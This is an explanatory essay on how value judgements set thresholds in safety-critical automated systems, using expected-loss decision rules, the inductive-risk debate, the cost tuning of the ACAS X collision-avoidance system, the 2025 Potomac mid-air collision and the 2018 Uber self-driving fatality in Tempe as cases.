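# Conflicts between performance and safety in AI design, and the value judgements that settle them

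## Why a system's function and its safety can conflict

Many AI systems do jobs in which a mistake can injure someone. A driverless car can hit a pedestrian, and an automated insulin pump can kill its user by delivering too much insulin. A system's *intended function* is the job people build it to do. *Harm avoidance*, which medical ethicists call non-maleficence, is the principle that a system should not injure people, whether or not it does its job well. Usually the two are compatible, because a taxi that hits pedestrians also does its job badly. They conflict when a system has to act on uncertain evidence, or when doing the job faster or more thoroughly adds risk. Designers can then get more of one only by accepting less of the other. How much less to accept is a *value judgement* about how important different outcomes are, which designers cannot make from data alone.

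When a self-driving car's camera picks up a blurred shape near the kerb that could be a person or a bin bag, the software estimates the probability that it is a person, and the car either brakes hard or drives on. Driving on when the shape is a person is a *missed hazard*, or false negative, and braking hard for a bin bag is a *false alarm*, or false positive. The estimate is almost never certain, so someone has to choose the probability at which the car brakes, called the *threshold*. A very low threshold makes the car brake repeatedly for bin bags, but with a high one it will eventually hit someone.

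### The rule for acting

The standard way to set a threshold is to compare expected losses. Write $p$ for the probability that the shape is a person, $L_{\text{false}}$ for the loss from a needless hard stop and $L_{\text{miss}}$ for the loss from failing to brake for a person, and count a correct response as costing nothing. Braking is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$. Driving on is wrong with probability $p$, so its expected loss is $p\,L_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is the better choice when

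$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{false}} < p\,L_{\text{miss}},$$

and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule for machine learning and noted that it can be right to act as if the less probable case were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a car may be right to brake for something that is almost certainly a bin bag.

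Suppose the designers rate a missed pedestrian as 1,000 times worse than a needless hard stop. The car should then brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If they rate it 100 times worse, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose the software estimates a 0.5% chance that the blurred shape is a pedestrian. Counting a needless stop as a loss of 1, braking has an expected loss of 0.995. Driving on has an expected loss of 5 at 1,000 to 1, so the car should brake, but only 0.5 at 100 to 1, so it should keep going. The sensor data and the estimate are the same in both cases, and the decision differs only because the designers made a different judgement about how bad it is to hit a pedestrian compared with jolting a passenger.

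Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so designers can use the rule without putting a dollar value on anyone's life. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, writes the threshold as $1/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. Its reported results use $\beta = 0.5$, which treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at two-thirds, so the rule has no built-in preference for caution.

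Doctors often read a threshold as the number of unnecessary interventions they would accept for each necessary one, which is probably easier to argue about. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of performing advanced surgery once the probability that a tumour is malignant reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. For the car, a threshold of 0.1% means accepting up to about 1,000 needless stops for each person it brakes for, and 1% means up to about 100.

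Keeping the default threshold still involves a value judgement. Machine-learning practitioners typically use 50%, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes as a convention that is well motivated when the two errors are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified. An engineer who kept that default in a pedestrian detector would be treating a death and a jolt from unnecessary braking as equally bad.

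The threshold can't be calculated unless both losses are stated. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this with cases such as a student who may be about to drop out of university. Needless support has a loss of 100 and a missed dropout a loss of 1,000, so the model should recommend support above a probability of about 9%. A second version replaces the loss for needless support with an irrelevant sentence about how long the support takes to deliver. The correct answer is then to report a probability, name the missing loss and make no decision. The paper also found that small language models, before special training, changed their probability estimates once the payoffs appeared. This is a mistake under the rule, because the stakes should affect the two losses and leave $p$ unchanged.

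The rule works only if the detector's probability estimates are accurate. Of the shapes it gives a 0.5% chance of being a person, about one in 200 should be a person. If the detector is overconfident at dusk, the car will brake too late whatever ratio its designers chose. A real car can also slow down gently, so it has several thresholds, each based on a separate comparison of losses.

### The trade-off curve

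A detector can run at any threshold. Plotting its missed hazards against its false alarms at each threshold produces a *trade-off curve*, the set of best available designs, on which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that in laboratory testing, only a more accurate test can reduce both kinds of error at once. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same curve for AI systems that recognise or predict things.

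Some illustrative figures show what a better detector does and does not change. Two detectors, each with two settings, examine 100,000 shapes, of which 100 are people. Each needless stop counts as a loss of 1, and other losses are measured on the same scale.

| Detector and setting | People missed | Needless stops | Total loss at 1,000 to 1 | Total loss at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, cautious | 1 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,100 |
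| Old, relaxed | 10 | 500 | 10,500 | 1,500 |
| New, cautious | 1 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| New, relaxed | 5 | 250 | 5,250 | 750 |

With either detector, someone who holds to 1,000 to 1 prefers the cautious setting, and someone who holds to 100 to 1 prefers the relaxed one. The new detector leaves each of them better off by their own standard, but they disagree as much as before. This is because the threshold depends on the ratio, and its formula has no term for the quality of the sensor. A sharper camera pushes more estimates towards 0% or 100%, so fewer shapes fall near the threshold, but it doesn't move the threshold.

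Moving the curve also costs money. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, which is why toxicologists do not keep enlarging their studies until the errors disappear. Horvitz and colleagues therefore treat how much effort an organisation puts into better data and models as a separate value judgement from the choice of threshold.

### What stands on each side

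So far, a needless stop has counted as a nuisance that causes a late arrival or a spilled coffee. This is a conflict between *function and safety*, because the car does its job less well so that pedestrians face less risk. Such a conflict can also arise without a detector. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a driverless car's speed, where putting more weight on fast travel may mean putting less on safe travel.

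A hard stop can also injure people, because the car behind may not stop in time, so designers have to weigh one danger against another. Suppose one needless hard stop in 500 injured someone as badly as missing a pedestrian would. Then $L_{\text{false}}$ would be at least 1/500 of $L_{\text{miss}}$, and the threshold could not sensibly fall below about 0.2%, even if the designers cared nothing for comfort or punctuality. Medicine has the same problem, because a false positive can lead to dangerous treatment for a healthy patient. Evidence can settle more of this kind of conflict than of one between function and safety. When the injuries on both sides are similar, much of the question is how often each happens, which can be measured.

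Measurement does less to settle conflicts between *one person's safety and another's*. Lowering the car's braking threshold moves risk from the pedestrian at the kerb to the people in the vehicle behind. Neither bought a ride, and a total injury count will not show that the risk has moved from one to the other. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses the parallel case of bail. Detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong harms the defendant, while releasing someone dangerous puts everybody else at risk, and how to weigh those claims is a substantive moral question. A decision-maker might reasonably give extra weight to the worst-off, or to avoiding large losses, and ethical frameworks differ on whether that is right. One braking threshold can involve all of these conflicts together, which is part of why people who argue about it so often misunderstand each other.

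### Inductive risk and the machine that must act

The idea that a standard of proof depends on how serious an error would be is older than machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, although evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on the ethical seriousness of a mistake. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient requires more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked themselves the question in that form.

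Philosophers call this *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. It makes the standard of proof depend on how bad each error would be. Institutions already set their standards this way. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, quotes a later passage by Douglas that gives two examples. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

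In her 2000 paper Douglas extended the argument to the earlier stages of research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides for that study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time, and the seven pathologists of 1990 had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which could harm public health, while calling them all malignant will tend to lead to rules that are stricter than necessary, at a cost to industry.

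People who label blurred frames to train a pedestrian detector are in much the same position. If they mark the doubtful ones "not a person", the trained detector will tend to give such shapes low probabilities, so a value judgement affects $p$ before anyone sets the threshold. The formula's division between evidence in $p$ and values in the losses therefore holds only roughly. Testing carries the same risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes: wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could deprive people of useful policies, while the opposite error could inflate hopes for algorithms and misdirect public money. Judging a detector accurate enough to sell is the same type of conclusion.

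Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that decisions depend on stakes but argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs far more confidence in the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone does not help, because it is too strict for the vet. If scientists report the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

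Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that to report that the probability is $p$ is already to accept the hypothesis that it is $p$, so reporting a probability still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view and allowed that the difficulties might be fatal. The dispute has continued. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. MacGillivray (2019) is closer to Jeffrey and wants value judgements kept out of the risk assessment and made in an explicit decision analysis, where people can see them. *Epistemic Virtues* holds that Rudner's paper does not establish the claim in its title. Douglas answers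 Jeffrey on practical grounds, arguing that people act on what scientists assert and that public officials cannot weigh risks that a pathologist took at the microscope and never reported.

Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists, his reply does not work for a machine that must act, because it assumes that one person estimates the probability and another decides what to do. A detector in a car can report only a probability of 0.5%, as Jeffrey's scientist would, but the rest of the car then has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake. There is no doctor or vet to make that decision in light of their own stakes. The car must either brake or not, just as, in Jeffrey's example, a skater on doubtful ice cannot arrange to fall in only part way. A language model can decline to choose when a problem is incomplete, but a moving car cannot, because driving on is also a choice.

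His own reasoning supports building the losses from mistakes into the machine. He objected to judging a hypothesis on its own because nobody can say how bad a mistake would be without knowing which action depends on it. With a braking system, everyone knows the action. He also calculated, for amusement, that if knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of seeking it, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is as low as 0.001, which is very close to the cautious car's threshold. Whoever sets that threshold makes the braking decision in advance for every shape the car will meet.

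Jeffrey's reply keeps some force for software that only advises. A program that shows a radiologist a probability leaves the decision to a person, although adding an alarm would give it a threshold again. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme in which somebody must state the acceptable failure rate before testing begins, on the ground that neither the training data nor the system's behaviour can supply it. That reasoning is hard to dispute. The scheme also bars the developer from choosing the rate, which needs a separate defence. Developers are able to choose one, so the question is whether it is legitimate for them to do so, and the legal tests of acceptable risk bear on that.

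### Tensions instead of lists of principles

During 2017 and 2018, companies, professional bodies and public institutions published many sets of principles for AI. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) explain why these give little help with a problem like setting the threshold. Nearly all of them ask that AI benefit people and not harm them, which most people can agree to because it commits them to very little. Different groups also interpret the same words differently, and the principles conflict in actual cases. One of their examples is a UK House of Lords committee's statement that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life is unacceptable unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some diagnostic algorithms are more accurate than doctors but may be unable to do that. Taken literally, the principle rules them out regardless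 of what patients would lose. The principles don't settle the case of the blurred shape either, because "be useful" and "do no harm" are both on the list and neither determines whether the threshold should be 0.1% or 1%.

Whittlestone and colleagues prefer to study *tensions*, which are conflicts, real or apparent, where pursuing one value or goal seems to require giving up another. A longer companion report, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, adds that the conflict arises from pursuing two values through a given technology, and that the values need not conflict in the abstract. The reasons for this approach are mostly practical. Tensions are specific enough to guide decisions, yet recur often enough that lessons from one case can be applied to others. Studying them also reveals disagreements hidden by shared words like "fairness" and shows researchers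 where a technical advance would be useful. The four tensions that the 2019 paper treats as central concern privacy, equal treatment, solidarity and dignity, not bodily injury. The closest entry in the companion report's longer list, efficiency versus safety, is about developing technology too quickly.

Their main distinction still applies well to injury. Some tensions are true dilemmas, in which gaining more of one value always means losing some of the other. Others are contingent on the current state of technology or society, and better design may remove them. If the shape at the kerb is blurred because the camera is poor in low light, a better camera will remove much of the conflict. A child standing behind a parked van is a harder case because no camera on the car can see them. The car has to drive slowly enough to stop, which makes every journey past parked vans longer. Roadside cameras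 might one day reduce even this conflict. The distinction is clear in theory, but Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how far new solutions could resolve these tensions.

For strict trade-offs, they call for a political process with extensive public engagement. They warn that weighing costs and benefits is not enough, because values are vague and numbers often hide value judgements. The same criticism could be made of the threshold formula. But a car that brakes at a 5% chance of a pedestrian behaves as if a missed pedestrian were 19 times worse than a needless stop, even if its designers never discussed that ratio or chose 5% for some other reason. Writing the ratio down lets other people object to it, and Horvitz and colleagues recommend documenting thresholds and the reasons for them, partly for accountability.

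Contingent tensions call for research, but research takes time, and anyone who deploys today's technology still has to trade performance against safety. Whittlestone and colleagues treat how long to wait as a tension in itself, between short-term and long-term interests. A company that launches self-driving cars this year must choose among the trade-offs that current technology allows. If it waits for a better detector, its would-be passengers are left with human drivers, who also hit pedestrians.

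## Aircraft collision warnings: putting a price on a needless alert

Every large airliner carries a computer that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed its planned successor, ACAS X, by expressing in numbers how bad a needless alert is compared with a near collision, then having a computer work out when to alert. They published the numbers, so anyone can see their initial value judgement and how they changed it after seeing the results.

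Pilots take about five seconds to react to a command to avoid a collision, and the aircraft needs more time to move, so the command must come while the two aircraft might still miss each other. Many commands will therefore turn out to be needless. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, warn that too many can make flights less efficient, cause a collision with a third aircraft, and lead pilots to stop complying. Some operators already switch the commands off when landing on parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together, according to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Switching them off also removes the protection if one aircraft strays into the other's path.

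### The hand-written rules of TCAS II

The system in service is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. Congress mandated TCAS after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. The equipment sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and height. If another aircraft might become a threat, the pilots get a *traffic advisory*. They hear "Traffic, Traffic", see the aircraft highlighted on a display, and need only look for it and get ready. If the danger grows, they get a *resolution advisory*, a command such as "Climb, Climb".

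Engineers wrote the rules for these commands by hand. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and works out how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilots respond after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation. Many other rules compensate for sensor errors and differences between pilots, and others determine when to strengthen or reverse a command.

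Aircraft sometimes change course, and pilots don't always follow TCAS commands. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew descended on an air traffic controller's instructions, against a TCAS command to climb, while the other followed a TCAS command to descend. The system's rules did not allow the reversal of commands that would have separated the aircraft. Engineers later dealt with that situation, but changing the rules is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years, although it contained few changes.

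Most TCAS commands are also needless. In recordings from busy US airports, more than 80% came during normal operations. About half came when aircraft passed each other with 500 feet of vertical separation and the pilots were keeping apart by sight, which is legal and common in the United States. The rules contain a judgement about how many needless commands are tolerable, but it is spread across so many time limits and distances that nobody can tell how many such commands an avoided collision is worth.

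### How ACAS X works out an advisory

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. The system's designers treat collision avoidance as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. The model has a set of situations, called states, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives a cost and the probability of every state that might come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on the earlier history of the encounter.

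In the simplest version that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe, a state has five parts: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the current command, including how soon the pilots will act on it. Dividing each part into steps gives 8.7 million states. The system can give no command, command a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or strengthen, reverse or end an earlier command.

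A probabilistic model describes how the aircraft move. Without a command, each aircraft's vertical speed changes randomly every second, usually by a small amount. The model assumes that pilots follow a first command after five seconds and a changed command after three. Later versions vary the delay, because real pilots' response times vary. The model weights every possible path by its probability, whereas TCAS II uses a single predicted path for each aircraft.

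The highest cost is for a near mid-air collision, which in aviation means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The last column below uses the published costs to show how many of each event would be as bad as one near collision.

| Event | Cost | Number equal to one near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 | 100 |
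| Reversed command | 0.01 | 100 |
| Strengthened command | 0.009 | 111 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 (a reward) | 10,000 seconds of lost reward |

The last step is *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action for every state by working backwards. At the moment of closest approach there is nothing left to decide, and the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the computer tries each action in each state. It adds the cost of the action to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the cheapest action. It then moves back another second and does the same again. In symbols, the lowest expected cost with $k$ seconds to go is

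$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next.

The calculation took less than a minute on one processor. The aircraft carries the finished table and, every second, looks up the action with the lowest penalty. When the sensors leave the state uncertain, it averages the stored penalties over the possible states, so even a small chance of a dangerous state affects the choice of action.

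One simulated encounter shows the difference this makes. An intruder is climbing towards an airliner above it. Four seconds in, TCAS II tells the airliner to climb, because straight-line projections suggest that it will stay above the intruder. Ten seconds later TCAS II tells it to descend instead. The intruder then levels off and descends as well, and the two nearly collide, passing 94 feet apart. In the same encounter, the ACAS X logic gives no alert for 15 seconds. It then commands a descent, which has an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for giving no alert and 0.020 for a climb. It strengthens the command eight seconds later, and the aircraft pass 396 feet apart. Waiting can be the best choice when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because a second or two may show which will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked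 on TCAS for years.

### What the costs imply

With these penalties, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.01 (one percentage point). The threshold formula gives almost the same value, 1/101, at 100 to 1, and the small difference arises because ACAS X penalizes every alert, including the necessary ones. The designers were therefore willing to accept up to 100 alerts for each near collision avoided, of which 99 would be needless. The reward for silence lowers this limit slightly. An alert that lasts 20 seconds forgoes 0.002 of that reward, which brings its total penalty to 0.012 and the limit to about 83 alerts.

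This limit applies to the least useful alert the system will issue, and the average alert is much more useful. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested an early version of the new logic in a million simulated head-on encounters. In about 13% of them, the aircraft would have passed within 100 feet vertically if nobody had acted. The new logic alerted 690,406 times, or about five alerts for each near collision avoided, and three near collisions still occurred. TCAS II alerted 994,317 times, and 169 still occurred. These encounters were a stress test. Most aircraft in real airspace are in no danger of colliding, so the number of alerts per avoided near collision would be higher there.

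A near collision is also much less bad than a collision. If, say, one near collision in ten ended in an impact, treating a near collision as 100 times as bad as an alert would mean treating an impact as 1,000 times as bad. Whether 100 to 1 seems cautious or reckless depends heavily on that fraction, which the cost table does not include.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from making the cost of an alert small compared with that of a near collision. Elsewhere in the same report they use 0.001 for an alert, which means accepting up to 1,000 alerts to prevent one near collision, and 0.1, which means accepting up to ten. They tested a version of the logic that allows for errors in the flight model, using encounters generated from nine months of radar data. With an alert cost of 0.01, it alerted in 96.3% of encounters and 0.03% ended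 in a near collision, compared with 83.1% and 0.29% at a cost of 0.1. Per million encounters, the higher cost avoids about 132,000 alerts but allows about 2,600 more near collisions, or roughly 51 fewer alerts for each additional near collision. Someone who would accept 100 alerts to prevent one near collision should therefore prefer 0.01, while someone who would accept only ten should prefer 0.1. Both settings were safer than TCAS II, which alerted in 92.9% of the encounters and had near collisions in 1.13%.

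Most of the 0.01 penalty for a needless alert is probably for disruption to pilots and controllers, which makes this largely a conflict between function and safety. If the penalty stood only for danger, about one in every 100 needless alerts would have to cause a near collision somewhere else, by sending an aircraft towards a third one or by teaching pilots to ignore the next command. The FAA's monitoring programme has recorded more than 100,000 encounters with TCAS alerts, which at that rate would have led to about 1,000 near collisions. That seems far too many, because near collisions are so rare that researchers have to simulate them.

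Designers can also put off choosing the penalty for an alert. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied it from zero to one and plotted the trade-off curve between safety and the alert rate. Designers can then set the level of safety they require and use the penalty that gives the fewest alerts, or set the highest alert rate they will tolerate and use the penalty that gives the most safety. Either way, they make the value judgement when they set the target.

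### Tuning the costs

The team tuned ACAS X mostly in this second way. Over fifteen months it went through nine versions of the costs. It tested each version on millions of simulated encounters and on replays of more than 100,000 real ones, and compared the results with those of TCAS II. TCAS II set the standard of acceptable risk, since ACAS X had to do at least as well on every measure, with safety taking priority. All nine versions were much safer than TCAS II, so the engineers could spend the later rounds making the alerts less disruptive.

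Holland and colleagues describe a process run by specialists and mention no role for passengers. The FAA's TCAS office paid for the work. A team of experts from several organisations reviewed the results, and the engineers then adjusted the costs that had produced whatever the experts disliked. Pilots influenced the goals through complaints they had made when TCAS was new, mainly about reversed commands and commands to cross the other aircraft's altitude. The team also had a simulator where people could fly with different versions of the logic. RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation, received briefings, but its formal work on the standard was not due to start until October 2013, after these nine rounds.

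The first version showed why such a review was necessary. It had a lower alert rate than TCAS II but issued nearly five times as many reversals, and in one encounter it reversed its command ten times in 21 seconds. Under the published penalties, each command in that sequence was the lowest-penalty option available at that step. No crew could have followed the sequence, and it did not resolve the encounter. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. They also raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grows with the difference between the commanded and current vertical speeds, so that "level off" is penalized less than "climb" for a crew that is about to level off anyway.

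These changes made the system better, but they also made the costs harder to interpret. Taken literally, an infinite cost means that no risk of collision could justify a second reversal. Probably no one on the team believed that. They wanted to stop second reversals, and an infinite cost was an effective way to do it, but ACAS X will now withhold one even in the rare encounter where it would save both aircraft. After nine rounds, the costs are whatever numbers produce advisories that the experts accept, so someone who wants to challenge the value judgement would do better to look at the performance targets.

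In the reported results, ACAS X was safer than TCAS II and issued fewer alerts. The standard measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 results it was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS II, a reduction of 46%, and ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts. By the ninth version, the risk was 59% lower than with TCAS II. Holland and colleagues give the fall in alerts as 59% in their summary but 50% in their discussion. They also report 28% fewer disruptive climb and descend commands. Strengthened commands rose by 6%, because ACAS X starts with the gentlest command that looks safe and strengthens it if necessary.

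The ninth version's risk ratios also show a conflict between one person's safety and another's. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a warning system, 36 happen with TCAS II and about 15 with ACAS X. About 16 of those with TCAS II and 8 of those with ACAS X are *induced*, meaning that they happen only because the system intervened, so roughly half of the remaining risk falls on people who would have been safe without it. The cost table assigns 1 to a near collision of either kind, but the analysts did not treat them quite equally. Holland and colleagues say that induced cases typically get more attention.

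All these figures come from simulations by the laboratory that designed the system, and their reliability depends on the encounters it simulated. In 2012 ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS II on approaches to parallel runways, because the flight model behind the table did not include such approaches. The engineers then built a separate table for them. Later FAA studies put the safety improvement at 20% and the reduction in alerts at 65%. These studies used different encounters, so their results are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, but they would be consistent with later tuning that gave up some safety for fewer alerts.

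### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet had a collision warning system, TCAS II, but the helicopter had no built-in system of this kind. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), TCAS worked as designed. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory but no command to climb or descend, and they did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

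They received no command because the collision happened at about 278 feet, and TCAS II blocks all climb and descend commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground or a climbing aircraft is less than 1,100 feet above it. Engineers set these limits to prevent needless alerts. Aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had been triggering commands in the cockpits of aircraft coming in to land, and a pilot who obeyed would have abandoned a safe landing.

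Blocking a command is equivalent to giving it an infinite cost in the cost table. Below 900 feet, TCAS II gives no command whether the chance of a collision is 1% or 99%, as if a needless command were worse than any crash. The limit was a crude workaround for TCAS's inability to tell an aircraft on the runway from one in the air. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of the original conflict, but the NTSB notes that the limits "were never adjusted".

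ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS II. The NTSB found that fitting it to the jet would have given the crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but no command. When investigators simulated the accident with a lower limit, the crew received a command and the risk of a mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Another simulation, reported in the NTSB's board meeting slides, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), kept the jet's limits unchanged and gave the helicopter ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development. This cut the risk of a near collision by more than 50%. The slides include one proposed recommendation to the FAA and one to RTCA.

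These results are strong evidence of the harm a missed hazard caused in one encounter, but simulating a collision cannot show how many needless commands a lower limit would produce across all the landings in which nothing goes wrong. That number could be large near Reagan airport, because helicopters regularly passed close to landing aircraft while their pilots kept clear by sight, which TCAS does not take into account. A needless command is also more dangerous near the ground, where there is little room to descend and the crew is already busy. Setting the new limit well would require a study like the nine rounds of tuning, with ordinary landings included.

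Designers could also replace a single cut-off height with something more flexible. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested in 2011 adding height above the ground to the state and attaching a large penalty to descend commands at low altitude, which would leave climb commands available. Designers could also raise the penalty for an alert gradually as the aircraft came down. At 300 feet, a 2% risk of collision might not justify interrupting a landing, while a 60% risk would.

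Better warnings would have been only the last line of defence. The NTSB traced the probable cause mainly to earlier decisions: the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not acted on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It listed the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. Relying on pilots to see each other kept traffic moving efficiently, so the designers of the airspace had also made a trade-off between performance and safety, though they published no cost table for it.

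### Slow deployment

RTCA's standard for ACAS Xa has been complete since 2018, but the NTSB reported in January 2026 that no ACAS Xa system was in operation. European approval was the obstacle for most of that time, because Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system that they could not certify for European airspace. European regulators accepted ACAS Xa only from March 2025, after the Washington collision. Nobody yet sold ACAS Xa hardware for the type of jet that crashed.

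No rule requires airlines to switch from TCAS to its replacement, although by the FAA's figures the replacement is safer and gives fewer alerts. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep making existing ones indefinitely. The NTSB expects airlines to be forced to switch only if TCAS parts become unavailable.

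## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake instead, but she was looking down.

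### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was crossing a street-lit road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

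| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
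| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay still. Uber had not programmed it to predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and it registered an emergency.

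Keeping the earlier positions would probably have made the car both safer and smoother, so discarding them was a defect rather than a trade-off. Uber did trade some safety for fewer false alarms in its rules for what happened next.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a *jerk* above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit means the brakes come on gradually. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her that it had started.

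If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software worked out whether the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

These rules left little chance of hard braking in a real emergency. An obstacle that already required more than the permitted braking would require even more a second later, when the car was closer. The car could brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the software had revised its estimate of the obstacle's path. During that second, Uber had in effect ruled out braking however great the danger, as the designers of TCAS II did with commands near the ground.

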